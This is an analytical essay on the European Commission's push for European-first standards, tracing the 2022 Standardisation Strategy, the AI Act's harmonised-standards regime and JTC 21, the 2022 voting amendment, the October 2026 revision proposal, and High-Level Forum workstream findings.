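# The European Commission's case for European-first AI standards, from the 2022 Standardisation Strategy to the AI Act requests

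## How European standards gain legal force and how they relate to ISO and IEC standards

A technical standard is a document that describes an agreed way to make, test or manage something, such as a plug, a toy or a company's software records. Private organisations write most standards, and firms choose whether to follow them. EU law recognises three of these organisations as European standardisation organisations: CEN for most industries, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. Their global counterparts include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

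For decades, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC worked closely with their global counterparts, ISO and IEC, and adopted much of what they produced. Under this system, a standard written by a private body could acquire legal weight, and it often originated at ISO or IEC. In February 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a strategy that treated standards as a matter of geopolitics and technological sovereignty, meaning the EU's ability to act on technology by its own rules without depending on foreign suppliers or rule-makers. It then asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. "European-first" is a fair description of this policy, though the Commission does not use the phrase.

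### From a legal requirement to a presumption

Since the 1980s, EU lawmakers have kept most technical detail out of product laws. They set "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve, and leave the methods to standards. Goodman (2023), in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box*, traces this division to a worry that legislation could not keep pace with industry. Laws on toys and explosives work this way, and the AI Act adopts the same approach.

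The Act's strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, those whose uses the Act lists as risky for health, safety or fundamental rights. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9, for instance, requires a provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, but it does not specify which tests to run or what evidence to keep. The Commission might want a standard to fill that gap.

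The process starts with a standardisation request, a formal decision the Commission adopts under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012). The request sets out what the standard must contain and when it is due. Before adopting it, the Commission must consult the European standardisation organisations and the EU-funded groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests, and submit the text to a committee of member states. The organisations then have one month to decide whether to accept, and as private bodies they can refuse. For AI, CEN and CENELEC accepted and assigned the drafting to their joint committee, JTC 21.

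Once the committee has a text, the Commission and the standards organisations assess it against the request. Private consultants do much of the reviewing, and Goodman notes that the Commission often declines to cite a standard, usually on their advice. When a standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, Regulation 1025/2012 obliges the Commission to publish its reference "without delay" in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Only the reference appears there, and the standards bodies normally continue to sell the full text.

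A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. It brings a legal benefit only once it is cited in the Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, in the 2024 wording reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), high-risk systems that conform to cited standards "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standards cover them. This presumption of conformity means that a provider that follows a cited risk-management standard need not prove from scratch that its methods satisfy Article 9, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. For certain high-risk systems, a provider that applies harmonised standards can also carry out the conformity assessment itself instead of bringing in an outside body.

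A member state or the European Parliament can challenge the presumption by objecting that a standard falls short of the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. If standards are missing or inadequate, the AI Act also lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. One of the conditions in SpringLex's *Article 41 Common specifications* (2024) is that the Commission has first asked the standards bodies to draft the standards.

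One AI standard, EN 18286, has already gone from draft to harmonised standard. It describes a quality management system for AI providers, of the kind Article 17 of the Act requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. Public comment on the draft began on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Following the standard would not by itself show that a system's training data satisfies Article 10 or that its accuracy satisfies Article 15.

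European standards are voluntary under Regulation 1025/2012, which defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A firm may meet the essential requirements by other means if it can prove that it has done so. But Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, call this difficult if not impossible for manufacturers, because they then bear the burden of proof and the commercial risk. That seems right for mature product sectors but premature for AI, where most of the standards are missing and providers have little choice but to work out their own means of compliance.

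Standards requested by the Commission make up around 20 percent of what the European bodies produce, according to *European standardisation* (2015), the European Parliament's summary of a Commission report. But the Commission has more say over these standards than over the rest, and they are where a preference for European texts has legal consequences.

### Who votes

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Company engineers do much of the drafting, but they take part through a national body, usually for a membership fee, and the national body casts the vote. An adopted European standard becomes a national standard in 34 countries, and conflicting national standards must be withdrawn. Consumer groups, trade unions and other societal organisations can take part, but the 2012 Regulation gives them no right to vote.

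Companies and other organisations, including those from outside Europe, join ETSI in their own name and vote as members. A foreign manufacturer can therefore represent itself in ETSI, while in CEN its staff can take part only if a national body accepts them. Regulation 1025/2012 originally left voting arrangements to the standards organisations. An amendment of December 2022 reserved for the national bodies the main decisions on standards requested by the Commission, including in ETSI.

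### The older practice of putting international standards first

ISO and IEC also consist of national bodies, but from all over the world. The Vienna agreement of 1991 links ISO to its European counterpart, CEN, and the Frankfurt agreement of 2016, which replaced an earlier arrangement, links IEC to CENELEC. HLF WS 4's *Alignment between European and International standards* (2025), the report of a working group in the Commission's High-Level Forum on standardisation, explains how these agreements work. For a project of global relevance, either the international or the European committee takes the lead, and experts from the other join in. The international and European organisations then vote on the same draft in parallel. If both approve it, it becomes both an international and a European standard. Under the Frankfurt agreement, CENELEC can also offer a new project to IEC first and adopt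 the result.

According to Gornet and Maxwell, almost 33 percent of CEN publications come from ISO, and 73 percent of CENELEC publications come from IEC. Drawing on earlier legal scholarship, they add that ISO and IEC texts take precedence even for harmonised standards, unless those texts cannot meet the Commission's request. ETSI has no global counterpart from which to adopt texts, and its own standards circulate internationally because its membership is international.

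Trade law also favours international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations where these exist or are nearly complete. Its Annex 3, a code of good practice, applies the same principle to bodies that write voluntary standards. A government may depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or a fundamental technological problem. The code allows standards bodies a similar exception and also lists an insufficient level of protection as a reason.

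Europe does not have to adopt an ISO standard on some aspect of AI, but it does need an accepted reason to depart from one. Preferring to write its own standard is not an accepted reason. A claim that the ISO text does too little to protect people's safety or rights is much stronger. It is somewhat unclear which duty governs harmonised standards, since they are voluntary in law but close to compulsory in many markets. The exceptions to each duty are similar enough that the practical argument is about the same under either.

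The 2012 Regulation fits this outlook. Its preamble presents European standardisation as helpful to industry "especially when established in coordination with the international standardisation bodies". In context, its phrase "the primacy of European standardisation" concerns relations with private forums and industry consortia, although it sounds like an early version of the 2022 policy. ISO and IEC appear as partners in the same passage.

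### Three routes to a European standard

CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international text unchanged, which is the quickest route. According to HLF WS 4, adoption normally takes one or two months when the text meets the European committee's conditions. A text meant to support an EU law also needs an annex linking its clauses to the legal requirements.

The European standards bodies can instead adopt the international text with changes, known as common modifications. When IEC is drafting a standard that Europe hopes to cite, CENELEC's corresponding committee and the Commission's consultants review the draft, and the consultants' comments go back to IEC. If IEC accepts the comments, Europe and IEC use the same text. If IEC's other members find them unsuitable, Europe attaches its own modifications, which may be formal or may change how a manufacturer has to design the product.

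The remaining route is the home-grown standard, which CEN and CENELEC write themselves, though the drafters may still reuse portions of an ISO or IEC text. If no international standard exists yet, ISO or IEC may later take up the European one.

The two committees that matter for AI are JTC 21, which is European, and SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee that writes international AI standards. iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, an entry in an online standards catalogue, gives JTC 21's official scope. The committee is to consider adopting SC 42's standards and to produce documents that underpin EU legislation, policies, principles and values.

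Those two tasks can conflict. JTC 21's catalogue includes an international standard, adopted as a European one, that gives organisations guidance on managing AI risk. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, shows why that standard would not serve Article 9 well. International work on AI risk tends to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. A bank could competently manage the risk that its credit-scoring system loses it money and still treat applicants unfairly. The brief adds that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, because a firm cannot demonstrate conformity with advice.

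The brief still supports using some international standards. The JRC expected that a forthcoming ISO and IEC taxonomy could be a solid foundation for transparency, with European requirements added to it, and that some cybersecurity controls in the existing ISO/IEC 27000 family would carry over. Article 40(3) of the Act, in the copy published by the consultancy DATUREX GmbH (2024), also asks participants to take into account existing international AI standards that are "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests". International standards therefore have to pass a European test first, and "interests" is a much broader term than the World Trade Organization's exceptions.

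### The James Elliott judgment

The Commission's close scrutiny of standards has a legal background in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14), which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided in 2016. An Irish builder had sued its supplier over stone aggregate that damaged a building, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such aggregate. The Court held that it could because the standard, though written by a private body, formed part of EU law through its legal effects. Gornet and Maxwell explain that the judges gave weight to the Commission's control over the procedure, since it requests the standard, supervises the work and decides on publication.

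After the judgment, a vague or defective clause in a standard whose reference the Commission had published was a defect in EU law. Litigants could bring it before EU judges, and the Commission was the obvious institution to answer for it. The judgment did not order the Commission to check standards more strictly, but a cautious legal service facing that risk will want to know what is in the text.

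Later cases supported the same view. In 2023 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, argued in the *Public.Resource.Org* case that the Commission should count as the institution that adopts harmonised standards, with the standards bodies as preparatory bodies. In March 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards that the Commission had refused to release. The European Ombudsman has since asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent as well, although CEN and CENELEC run the committees (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

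Stricter checks make all three routes harder, but probably affect international texts most. A European committee can redraft a clause to satisfy the Commission's consultants, but an ISO committee has members from countries such as Japan, Canada or Brazil who gain nothing from a closer fit with EU law and may reasonably refuse. Some of the shift towards standards developed in Europe may therefore result more from legal caution than from geopolitics, although the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

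### The Brussels effect and influence inside ISO and IEC

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad through the market. A firm selling in Europe has to meet European rules. If making a second version of the product for other countries would cost more than it saves, the firm sells the European version everywhere, without any foreign government having to agree. Foreign governments sometimes copy the rules later, and Goodman expected the AI Act to influence other jurisdictions in this way.

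Applied to standards, the idea is that a standard written in Europe can become a global one by default. An American company that reorganises its testing to follow a JTC 21 standard might well keep a single testing process for all its customers. But it might not, because software is easy to vary by region, and a company can switch off a feature in Europe or add a control only there. The standard is more likely to change how a company develops its systems everywhere, because running two development processes is expensive, than to change what users outside Europe see.

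European national bodies influence ISO and IEC standards through persuasion and staffing. They send experts, run committee secretariats, propose drafts and vote, and the provisions they secure become part of a text that other countries have also agreed to. That text can reach firms with no European customers, which is difficult through the Brussels effect. The European bodies have to compromise, however, because Chinese and American delegates are also trying to shape the standards.

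Europe can pursue both, for example by writing a standard itself and later submitting it to ISO. But few people understand both AI testing and standards drafting, and an expert who spends the year in JTC 21 has less time for SC 42.

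## The February 2022 Strategy and Thierry Breton's argument

The European Commission wanted influence through both channels when it published *An EU Strategy on Standardisation* (COM(2022) 31) on 2 February 2022. The ten-page strategy came with a proposal to change who votes on standards that the Commission requests, a report on how the 2012 Regulation had worked, and a work programme for the year. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, made the political case for the package.

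### The argument in steps

Without the programme details, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Other powers use standards to win markets for their own industries.
2. Europe's competitiveness, technological sovereignty and values depend on how well Europeans do in international standard-setting.
3. The European system is slow, and in ETSI some multinationals have too many votes.
4. So the EU should set priorities centrally, keep decisions on requested standards with its national bodies, and coordinate its positions abroad.

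The Commission writes that many countries outside the EU take "an assertive stance" on standards and that this gives their companies an edge in reaching markets and rolling out technology. It does not name any country as a rival. It mentions China once, as a partner for dialogue, and the United States as a like-minded country.

Standards affect sovereignty partly because a company whose method becomes the standard already makes a compliant product, while its competitors have to redesign theirs or pay for a licence. A standard can also settle politically important choices, such as what data a camera keeps. The Commission concludes that the EU's green and digital ambitions "will fall short if the accompanying standards are defined by other regions".

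The 2022 Standardisation Strategy criticises the European system for being slow, above all on new technologies. It says the system "often fails to deliver in a timely manner" in these areas, while private consortia, many led by non-European companies, work faster.

The Commission complains more specifically that some multinationals have acquired more votes in ETSI than the bodies that represent all interested parties. It cites the *James Elliott* judgment here, which makes sense because if a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, a company with many votes helps make that law.

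To address these complaints, the Commission promised a High-Level Forum to advise on priorities and a Chief Standardisation Officer, supported by an "excellence hub" of in-house experts, to oversee standards work across its departments. It also promised a mechanism for member states and national bodies to share information and coordinate their approach to ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. It would use trade agreements and development money to promote European and international standards in other countries.

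In the European Commission's *New approach to enable global leadership of EU standards* (2022), the press release issued the same day as the Strategy, Breton said that Europe's sovereignty and values would rely on "our ability to be a global standard-setter" and that the Strategy would "create the conditions for European standards to become global benchmarks". According to Agence Europe's *Strategic autonomy, European Commission wants to “regain control” of standardisation process* (2022), he told reporters "We are trying to regain control" and complained that Europe had long left itself exposed "to all winds" from abroad.

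Being a global standard-setter and regaining control are different goals. A country can have great influence at ISO and still accept many texts it did not write. Control is about who decides at home, and the press release also says that standards supporting EU policy and legislation "must be decided by European players". This is the closest the 2022 package comes to a European-first rule. It concerns only who decides, so a committee of European national bodies could satisfy it by voting to adopt an ISO standard word for word.

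### What the Strategy contains on AI

In the strategy, the Commission listed six "standardisation urgencies", fields in which it wanted standards quickly to avoid dependence on others: COVID-19 vaccine and medicine production, recycling of critical raw materials, clean hydrogen, low-carbon cement, the certification of chips, and data standards. AI is not on the list, although chips and data matter to it.

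The strategy's main text uses the term "artificial intelligence" once, in a passage on skills. The Commission expected that people who draft standards would need new expertise in AI, data protection and cybersecurity, just as many experienced drafters were about to retire. The strategy also names facial recognition, an application of AI, as a sensitive area in which other regions have taken the lead in international technical committees. Its other examples are lithium batteries and digital twins (computer models that mirror physical objects).

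The Commission mentions the AI Act, then still a proposal, in a footnote listing draft laws that would let it adopt common specifications. The footnote also lists proposals on batteries, machinery, and hydrogen and gas. The Commission describes common specifications as a fallback, for instance when harmonised standards are late or the drafters cannot agree. The footnote probably mattered more for AI than the line about facial recognition, because it concerned a legal power the Commission would later hold over AI standards.

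Two companion documents went further. The annex to the 2022 work programme lists standards for AI as item 63. Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president for digital policy, opened her statement in the press release with AI, saying that protecting data in AI systems and securing phones against hacking both rely on standards and "must be in line with EU democratic values".

AI was one of many items on the Commission's list in February 2022. The Strategy made a general argument that the Commission could later apply to AI, but did not show that the argument held for AI.

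### What the argument supports

If the Commission was right about the rivals, the stakes and the slowness, then Europeans should put more effort into standards, but it doesn't follow that they should write their own instead of adopting those of ISO and IEC.

The European Commission attributed Europe's weakness in international standard-setting to poor coordination. It wrote that member states, standards bodies and companies do not share resources effectively, so others lead the international committees. The natural remedy is to send more people to those committees and have them agree on a position beforehand. The Commission also praised the EU's "good track record in translating international standards to European standards", and it wanted trade agreements to encourage partner countries to adopt international standards. It is harder to ask this of partners if Europe itself often departs from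 those standards.

One passage does lean towards European standards. The Commission expected new sustainability rules for products to require standards written for the European market, and wanted the EU to then promote their adoption worldwide. Even here, its reason is that a new EU law creates a gap in standards. It does not suggest that an ISO or IEC text is worse because of where it comes from.

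The case for preferring a European standard also requires that the international text does not fit EU law and that ISO or IEC will not change it. The Commission hints at this when it writes that the solutions other regions promote are "often incompatible with the EU's values, policies and regulatory framework". But it cites no standard or clause, and it does not count committee chairs, proposals or votes to show that others have taken the lead. The claim about facial recognition may well be true, but a reader cannot check it from the Strategy.

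Someone could supply the missing premise separately for each field. The JRC's 2024 brief partly did this for AI by comparing international work on risk with the aims of the AI Act. Such a comparison can justify a European text on risk management while leaving room for an ISO text on terminology, a distinction that Breton's general remarks about control cannot support.

The complaint about slowness is better supported, though the evidence came later. In a follow-up to a parliamentary committee's dialogue with the Commission, CEN and CENELEC give an average of 6.1 years from the Commission's request for a standard to the standard's citation in the Official Journal. The figure comes from the Commission's own evaluation of the 2012 Regulation and is based on 2024 data. CEN and CENELEC call this much shorter than before the Regulation, but still too long.

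CEN and CENELEC attribute 1.2 of those years to the steps after publication: 0.3 years for the two bodies to offer a standard for citation and 0.9 for the Commission to cite it. The Commission has since reduced its share to 0.7 years, and the standards bodies no longer wait to submit standards in quarterly batches. The work before publication accounts for the rest, nearly five years.

Industry groups blame much of the delay on the Commission's own checks. *Joint statement Common Specifications*, an industry statement published by the Spanish standards body UNE, reports that as of August 2022 the Commission's consultants had approved on average only 19 percent of the harmonised standards they assessed. The European garden machinery federation (EGMF), which signed the statement, lists late citation and the consultant system as the main problems.

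The consultants may have been right to reject the drafts, so a low approval rate does not show who is at fault. But it does weaken the argument that slow standard-setting is a reason to put European standards first. The consultants also assess home-grown standards, which have to be written from scratch, whereas CEN and CENELEC can skip most of the drafting when they start from a suitable ISO text. If speed were the only concern, the Commission would want more international standards. Home-grown standards save time only where the international text would need so much rewriting that starting again is quicker.

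### The objection from ECIPE and the Commission's reply

The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, published the most detailed criticism. Its paper *In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, by Bauer, Erixon and colleagues, accepts that the EU needs to respond to China's rise in standard-setting but criticises the change in voting, which it compares to "cracking a nut with a sledgehammer".

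They argue that ETSI owes its success to its openness. It has member companies from more than 60 countries, and companies that help to write a standard are more likely to use it. If Europe limits their role, some may develop their own standards or turn to those of other countries. That would create several competing standards without increasing the EU's influence.

They also expect the reform to work against its own aims. Giving the decision to national bodies replaces one European discussion with about 30 national ones. Small companies cannot follow them all, but multinationals with offices across Europe can, so the companies the Commission is worried about might end up with more influence. Standards may also take longer if every national body has to settle its position first.

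Bauer and colleagues cite 3GPP, the partnership that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, as evidence of European strength. In 2022, companies from the EU made up 28 percent of its members, American companies 21 percent and Chinese companies 15 percent. The figures count each corporate group once, under the country of its parent company, so Chinese or American subsidiaries in Europe do not inflate the European share.

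These numbers are a useful check on any general claim that Europe is declining, and the Commission offered nothing comparable, but they do not refute the claim. Membership is a weak measure of influence, since some members contribute hundreds of proposals and others hardly any. A single year of data cannot show whether Europe's share is falling. Mobile telecoms is also a traditional European strength, home to Ericsson and Nokia, so one would expect Europe to look good there, and facial recognition could be quite different.

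The Commission's best reply is that the reform changes less than ECIPE fears. It covers only the standards that the Commission requests, and ETSI's other work can go on as before. In the press release, the Commission promised that the system would "remain open, transparent, inclusive and impartial" and said the aim was to prevent "undue influence" on decisions from outside the EU and the European Economic Area (EEA). A foreign company can still send engineers and propose text, but it can no longer outvote national bodies on a document with legal effects in Europe.

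That seems a good answer to the charge of closing the system. It is weaker against the point about multinationals, because a company that can no longer vote in ETSI can still join several national bodies through its subsidiaries. Bauer and colleagues would rather help more European firms take part, which would address the Commission's worry without changing the voting rules. The two measures are compatible, and the Strategy also includes some support for small firms and researchers.

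German industry was friendlier to the Commission's plan. *European Standardisation Strategy*, a short statement by the Federation of German Industries (BDI), calls a strong European system central to technological sovereignty and finds "good approaches" in the plan. It supports the direction of the policy, even though the companies BDI represents export worldwide and have little reason to want separate European and international standards.

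### The voting amendment of 2022

The change in voting became law in December 2022 as Regulation 2022/2480. The Council, which represents the member states, had adopted its position in May and reached a provisional deal with the European Parliament on 12 October, as EUbusiness reported in *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (2022).

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council and European Parliament agree on adapting EU standardisation rules*, which reproduces the Council's announcement, shows the member states' priorities. They wanted to let only representatives of national bodies take part in the decisions, confirm that other interested parties matter, and clarify the role of third countries. The last point presumably arose because CEN and CENELEC have members outside the EU and EEA, such as the British and Turkish standards bodies.

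The amendment probably made little difference to AI standards. National bodies already cast the votes in CEN and CENELEC, so the amendment mainly affected ETSI, which the Commission later left out of its AI request. The amendment also does not stop national delegates from choosing an international text.

### The proposal of October 2026

The Strategy also announced an evaluation of the whole 2012 Regulation, to start in the second quarter of 2022. The Commission completed the evaluation in July 2025 and held a public consultation that autumn, according to *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (EESC, 2026), a summary of a hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee. By then the emphasis had moved towards speed. When the European Commission (2025) opened the consultation, it described delays as a key barrier in the single market, though it still hoped to strengthen the EU's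 influence in international standardisation.

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the one from 2012. Stéphane Séjourné, the executive vice-president in charge of industrial policy, sounded much like Breton: Europe had to keep setting the rules "rather than simply follow standards designed elsewhere". EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) sets out the main measures:

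- **International standards:** The EU would coordinate its positions more closely in international standardisation and promote European interests there, while staying in line with World Trade Organization principles.
- **Common specifications:** These would remain a "targeted fallback measure", with clearer rules on their use.
- **Other standards bodies:** Organisations besides CEN, CENELEC and ETSI could contribute technical work where a need is urgent or highly specialised.
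- **Outside documents and interim texts:** The Commission could make more use of external technical specifications, under conditions, and companies could rely on interim documents while a full standard is in preparation.

The proposal also includes deadlines for requested standards and free access to standards developed under EU law. The Commission expects the measures to cut the average development time from six years to four. According to CEN and CENELEC's figures, citing every standard on the day of its publication would save only 1.2 years, so drafting and assessment would also have to get faster.

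The opening to other standards bodies is the biggest departure from the 2022 strategy. The Dutch news agency ANP reports in *EU-normen buiten Europa* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) that the Commission could, in exceptional cases and with the member states' consent, have standards set outside the EU. ANP names AI, cybersecurity and batteries as possible sectors. *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, describes this as a power to send standardisation requests to other organisations, which goes further than letting them contribute technical work.

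In 2022 the Commission complained that consortia led by non-European companies were faster than the European system. Four years later it proposed to use some outside bodies itself. In AI it might turn to a body such as IEEE, the engineers' association, which the Strategy listed among the global forums where Europe should be more active. Member states would have to consent, so European players could still veto the use of an outside body, but they would not necessarily write the standard or vote on its content. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 press release, and it suggests that the Commission is now willing to give up some European control for speed.

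The new proposal also includes a Centre of Excellence for European standardisation, which ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ traces to the excellence hub and Chief Standardisation Officer in the 2022 Strategy. The Centre would coordinate the Commission's internal and international standards work and its relations with the standards bodies. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ likes the idea but wants more detail on appointments and how the Centre would operate.

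### Reactions to the proposal

CEN and CENELEC, which have the most to lose from competition, objected within days. According to Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026), they support faster standards but warn that parts of the proposal could weaken and fragment the system it is meant to improve. The warning is reasonable despite their clear interest, because an outside body may draft quickly by consulting fewer people, and the national bodies bring in consumers and small firms that a consortium might never hear from.

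Groups close to the software industry take the opposite view. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal as a step in the right direction, writing for OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open-source software and open standards. Many important software standards already come from organisations that EU law does not recognise.

EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) reports that SMEunited, an association of small businesses, fears the proposed law would reduce their role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), dated 3 December, three small-business organisations welcome the law's objectives but ask for stronger representation.

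Common specifications remain contentious. Omnibus IV, a separate Commission proposal, contains a different procedure for them, and ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ asks the Commission to settle on one approach and keep them as a last resort. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) had made a similar request in *Common Specifications*, which would limit them to well-defined exceptional cases. EGMF adds that they could become a technical barrier to trade under World Trade Organization rules. Common specifications are the most European of the options because the Commission adopts them itself, and exporters seem to like them least.

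German manufacturers had made their priorities clear before the proposal appeared. In *Securing Europe’s Competitive Edge on the International Market* (2025), the machine builders' association VDMA supported a revision that would keep the system "internationally aligned". Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, called a high degree of international alignment critical for competitiveness. In *Regulation (EU) No. 1025/2012 on European Standardisation*, BDI expressed "increasing concern" about the system and asked for a targeted revision instead of a replacement. The Strategy promised to protect the competitiveness of the companies these associations represent, and standards that work only in Europe impose costs on many of them.

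Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the new regulation. Until they do, the 2012 Regulation applies, with its 2022 voting rules, and the Commission can address its standardisation requests only to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

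## The High-Level Forum and its comparison of European and international standards

In January 2023 the Commission set up the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, which the 2022 Strategy had announced. This expert group advises the Commission and does not write standards. Thierry Breton chaired its first meeting and said the Forum would make the EU "more strategic, more assertive and better coordinated" in global standard-setting, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First meeting of the High-Level Forum picks out strategic standardisation needs*. He named clean technology, critical raw materials and quantum technology as key areas, but not AI.

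The Forum has 55 members out of a maximum of 60, according to CEN-CENELEC's *High-Level Forum on Standardization*. They come from European governments, standards bodies, industry, civil society and academia. A sub-group of their representatives, the "sherpas", prepares the technical work, which the full Forum then discusses and endorses. The Forum also advises the European Commission on the priorities in the Commission's annual work programme for standards.

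Members of the High-Level Forum seem to value it. A March 2025 presentation to member states, published by the Council of the EU, reports that the Forum's members unanimously wanted to extend its mandate and use it for "more strategic and political purposes". The Commission extended the mandate by three years that September, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce.

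Much of the Forum's work takes place in 15 workstreams. Some deal with a sector. CEN-CENELEC's *The reports of three HLF workstreams are now available* (2024) covers those on wind power, critical raw materials and data interoperability. Others deal with the standards system, including how open the national bodies are and how civil society can take part in international work. Workstream 12 covers AI, and workstream 4 compared European with international standards.

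### What workstream 12 did on AI

Workstream 12 was mostly an information campaign. By May 2024 it had published a set of explanatory videos, according to ETUC's newsletter (2024). In 15 clips from a JTC 21 meeting in Dublin, national delegates answered questions such as how to get more companies to use AI standards.

Its final report was out by February 2026. ETUC's newsletter (2026) lists three aims: to raise awareness of the AI standards, bring more people into the drafting and explain what the standards would cover. ETUC describes the report as an overview of the actions taken and mentions no recommendations, so there was apparently little for the Commission to accept or reject. It is also hard to tell whether the campaign brought anyone in. JTC 21 surveyed its participants in spring 2025 and received 146 responses from 195 eligible people, but a single survey cannot show whether participation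 changed.

The Forum's more concrete advice on AI came from a workshop that workstream 4 held with 27 experts in October 2023. According to HLF WS 4, the experts wanted general AI standards before sector-specific ones, and proper funding for groups that represent society. They also wanted politicians to decide how to balance competing rights before engineers wrote those choices into a standard, and they advised against common specifications.

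JTC 21 did begin with general standards, though the Commission's request from five months earlier may explain that better than the workshop does. Lawmakers kept common specifications in the AI Act anyway.

### Workstream 4's attempt to measure divergence

The industry association Orgalim led workstream 4. The workstream's 18 supporting members were five member states, CENELEC and ETSI, eight business associations, and groups representing consumers, workers and the environment. They set out to examine the "international first" principle and its effect on technological sovereignty, using machinery and AI as cases.

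They then dropped AI to avoid duplicating workstream 12, and passed on their conclusions so far. But workstream 12 was explaining AI standards to the public, not comparing European standards with international ones. It seems that nobody in the Forum made the full comparison for AI, the field where it mattered most to the Commission's argument.

For machinery, the group first had to agree on what it was measuring. It settled on these terms:

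- **Temporary decoupling:** more than two years have passed since the international standard came out, and the Official Journal still does not cite it.
- **Partial decoupling:** Europe has changed the international text in a way that affects how a manufacturer designs the product.
- **Full decoupling:** the Official Journal cites an earlier version, but the European committee has decided not to seek citation of a newer one.
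- **Non-equivalence:** the harmonised standard has no international counterpart, or a completely different one.

The group avoided the word "misalignment" because it implies that every European standard should match an international one. The group thought some non-equivalence could be "healthy" where EU law or values require it.

Figures on the share of international standards were much harder to get. In October 2023 the Commission counted 36 percent of harmonised machinery standards as international in origin. CEN and CENELEC had put the figure at 30 percent that August. The two sides count differently. CEN and CENELEC include amendments and corrections, and treat these as European even when the underlying standard is international.

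A machinery expert's preliminary analysis found that about 90 percent of the harmonised standards on the electrical side (CENELEC and IEC) had been developed internationally, but only 30 percent on the CEN and ISO side. Among the broad standards that apply to many kinds of machine, the shares rose to 100 percent and almost 60 percent. So most machinery standards may have been developed in Europe only because so many of them cover narrow product types, such as garden machinery.

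Orgalim also looked at how long standards in two technical committees took from start to finish. The times ranged from under a year to more than ten years, but a check found inconsistencies in the data. The workstream said that, despite extensive effort, it could not report "any conclusive data" on alignment in machinery.

Even reliable figures on where standards originated would not measure how far European standards diverge from international ones, because Europe may have heavily rewritten an international text, and a home-grown standard may exist only because nobody else needed one. At the workshop, the Commission gave figures for all sectors. Of roughly 3,650 standards cited in support of EU law, 656 came from ISO, 823 from IEC and 600 from ETSI, which leaves about 1,570, or 43 percent, as home-grown. The Commission had no data on why those standards were home-grown. Given how long standards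 take to develop, most of them must predate the 2022 Strategy, so Europe already routinely wrote its own standards before Breton made a geopolitical case for doing so.

The workstream recommended recording three dates for each standard (international publication, European adoption and citation) and publishing the results in a regular scoreboard. It also called for a publicly funded research project to work out the method. In its later position on revising the 2012 Regulation, Orgalim still asked for a system to track where harmonised standards originate and how they align.

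### How the members rated the two approaches

Without data, the group listed arguments for and against each approach and rated each argument's importance as low, medium or high. It did this through a written consultation and an online meeting. The table summarises the ratings by HLF WS 4.

| | Home-grown standards | Internationally developed standards |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits, high** | European influence on content; attention to EU policy; funding and access for societal groups | One standard for global sales; better expertise; a reason for European experts to take part internationally; influence on topics that matter to Europe; fewer trade barriers |
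| **Benefits, medium** | Later uptake abroad (the Brussels effect); simpler planning | More experts; links to related topics; less duplication; spread of European policies through participation |
| **Risks, high** | Extra costs and lost competitiveness abroad; too few experts in niche sectors; the Commission's formal demands | Weaker reflection of European values; costly participation; lack of funding; tight budgets at national bodies; the Commission's formal demands |
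| **Risks, medium** | Products that don't work together across markets; poor fit where other countries lead | Subsidised foreign experts; competition over content; less influence on procedure |

These ratings reflect what the members cared about and are weak evidence of what happens in practice. The group did not publish who gave which rating or how it settled disagreements. No argument received a "low", so the scale did little to separate strong points from minor ones, and counting the "highs" in each column would be a mistake. Business associations, including Orgalim, made up nine of the 19 participants, and exporters have an interest in a single global standard.

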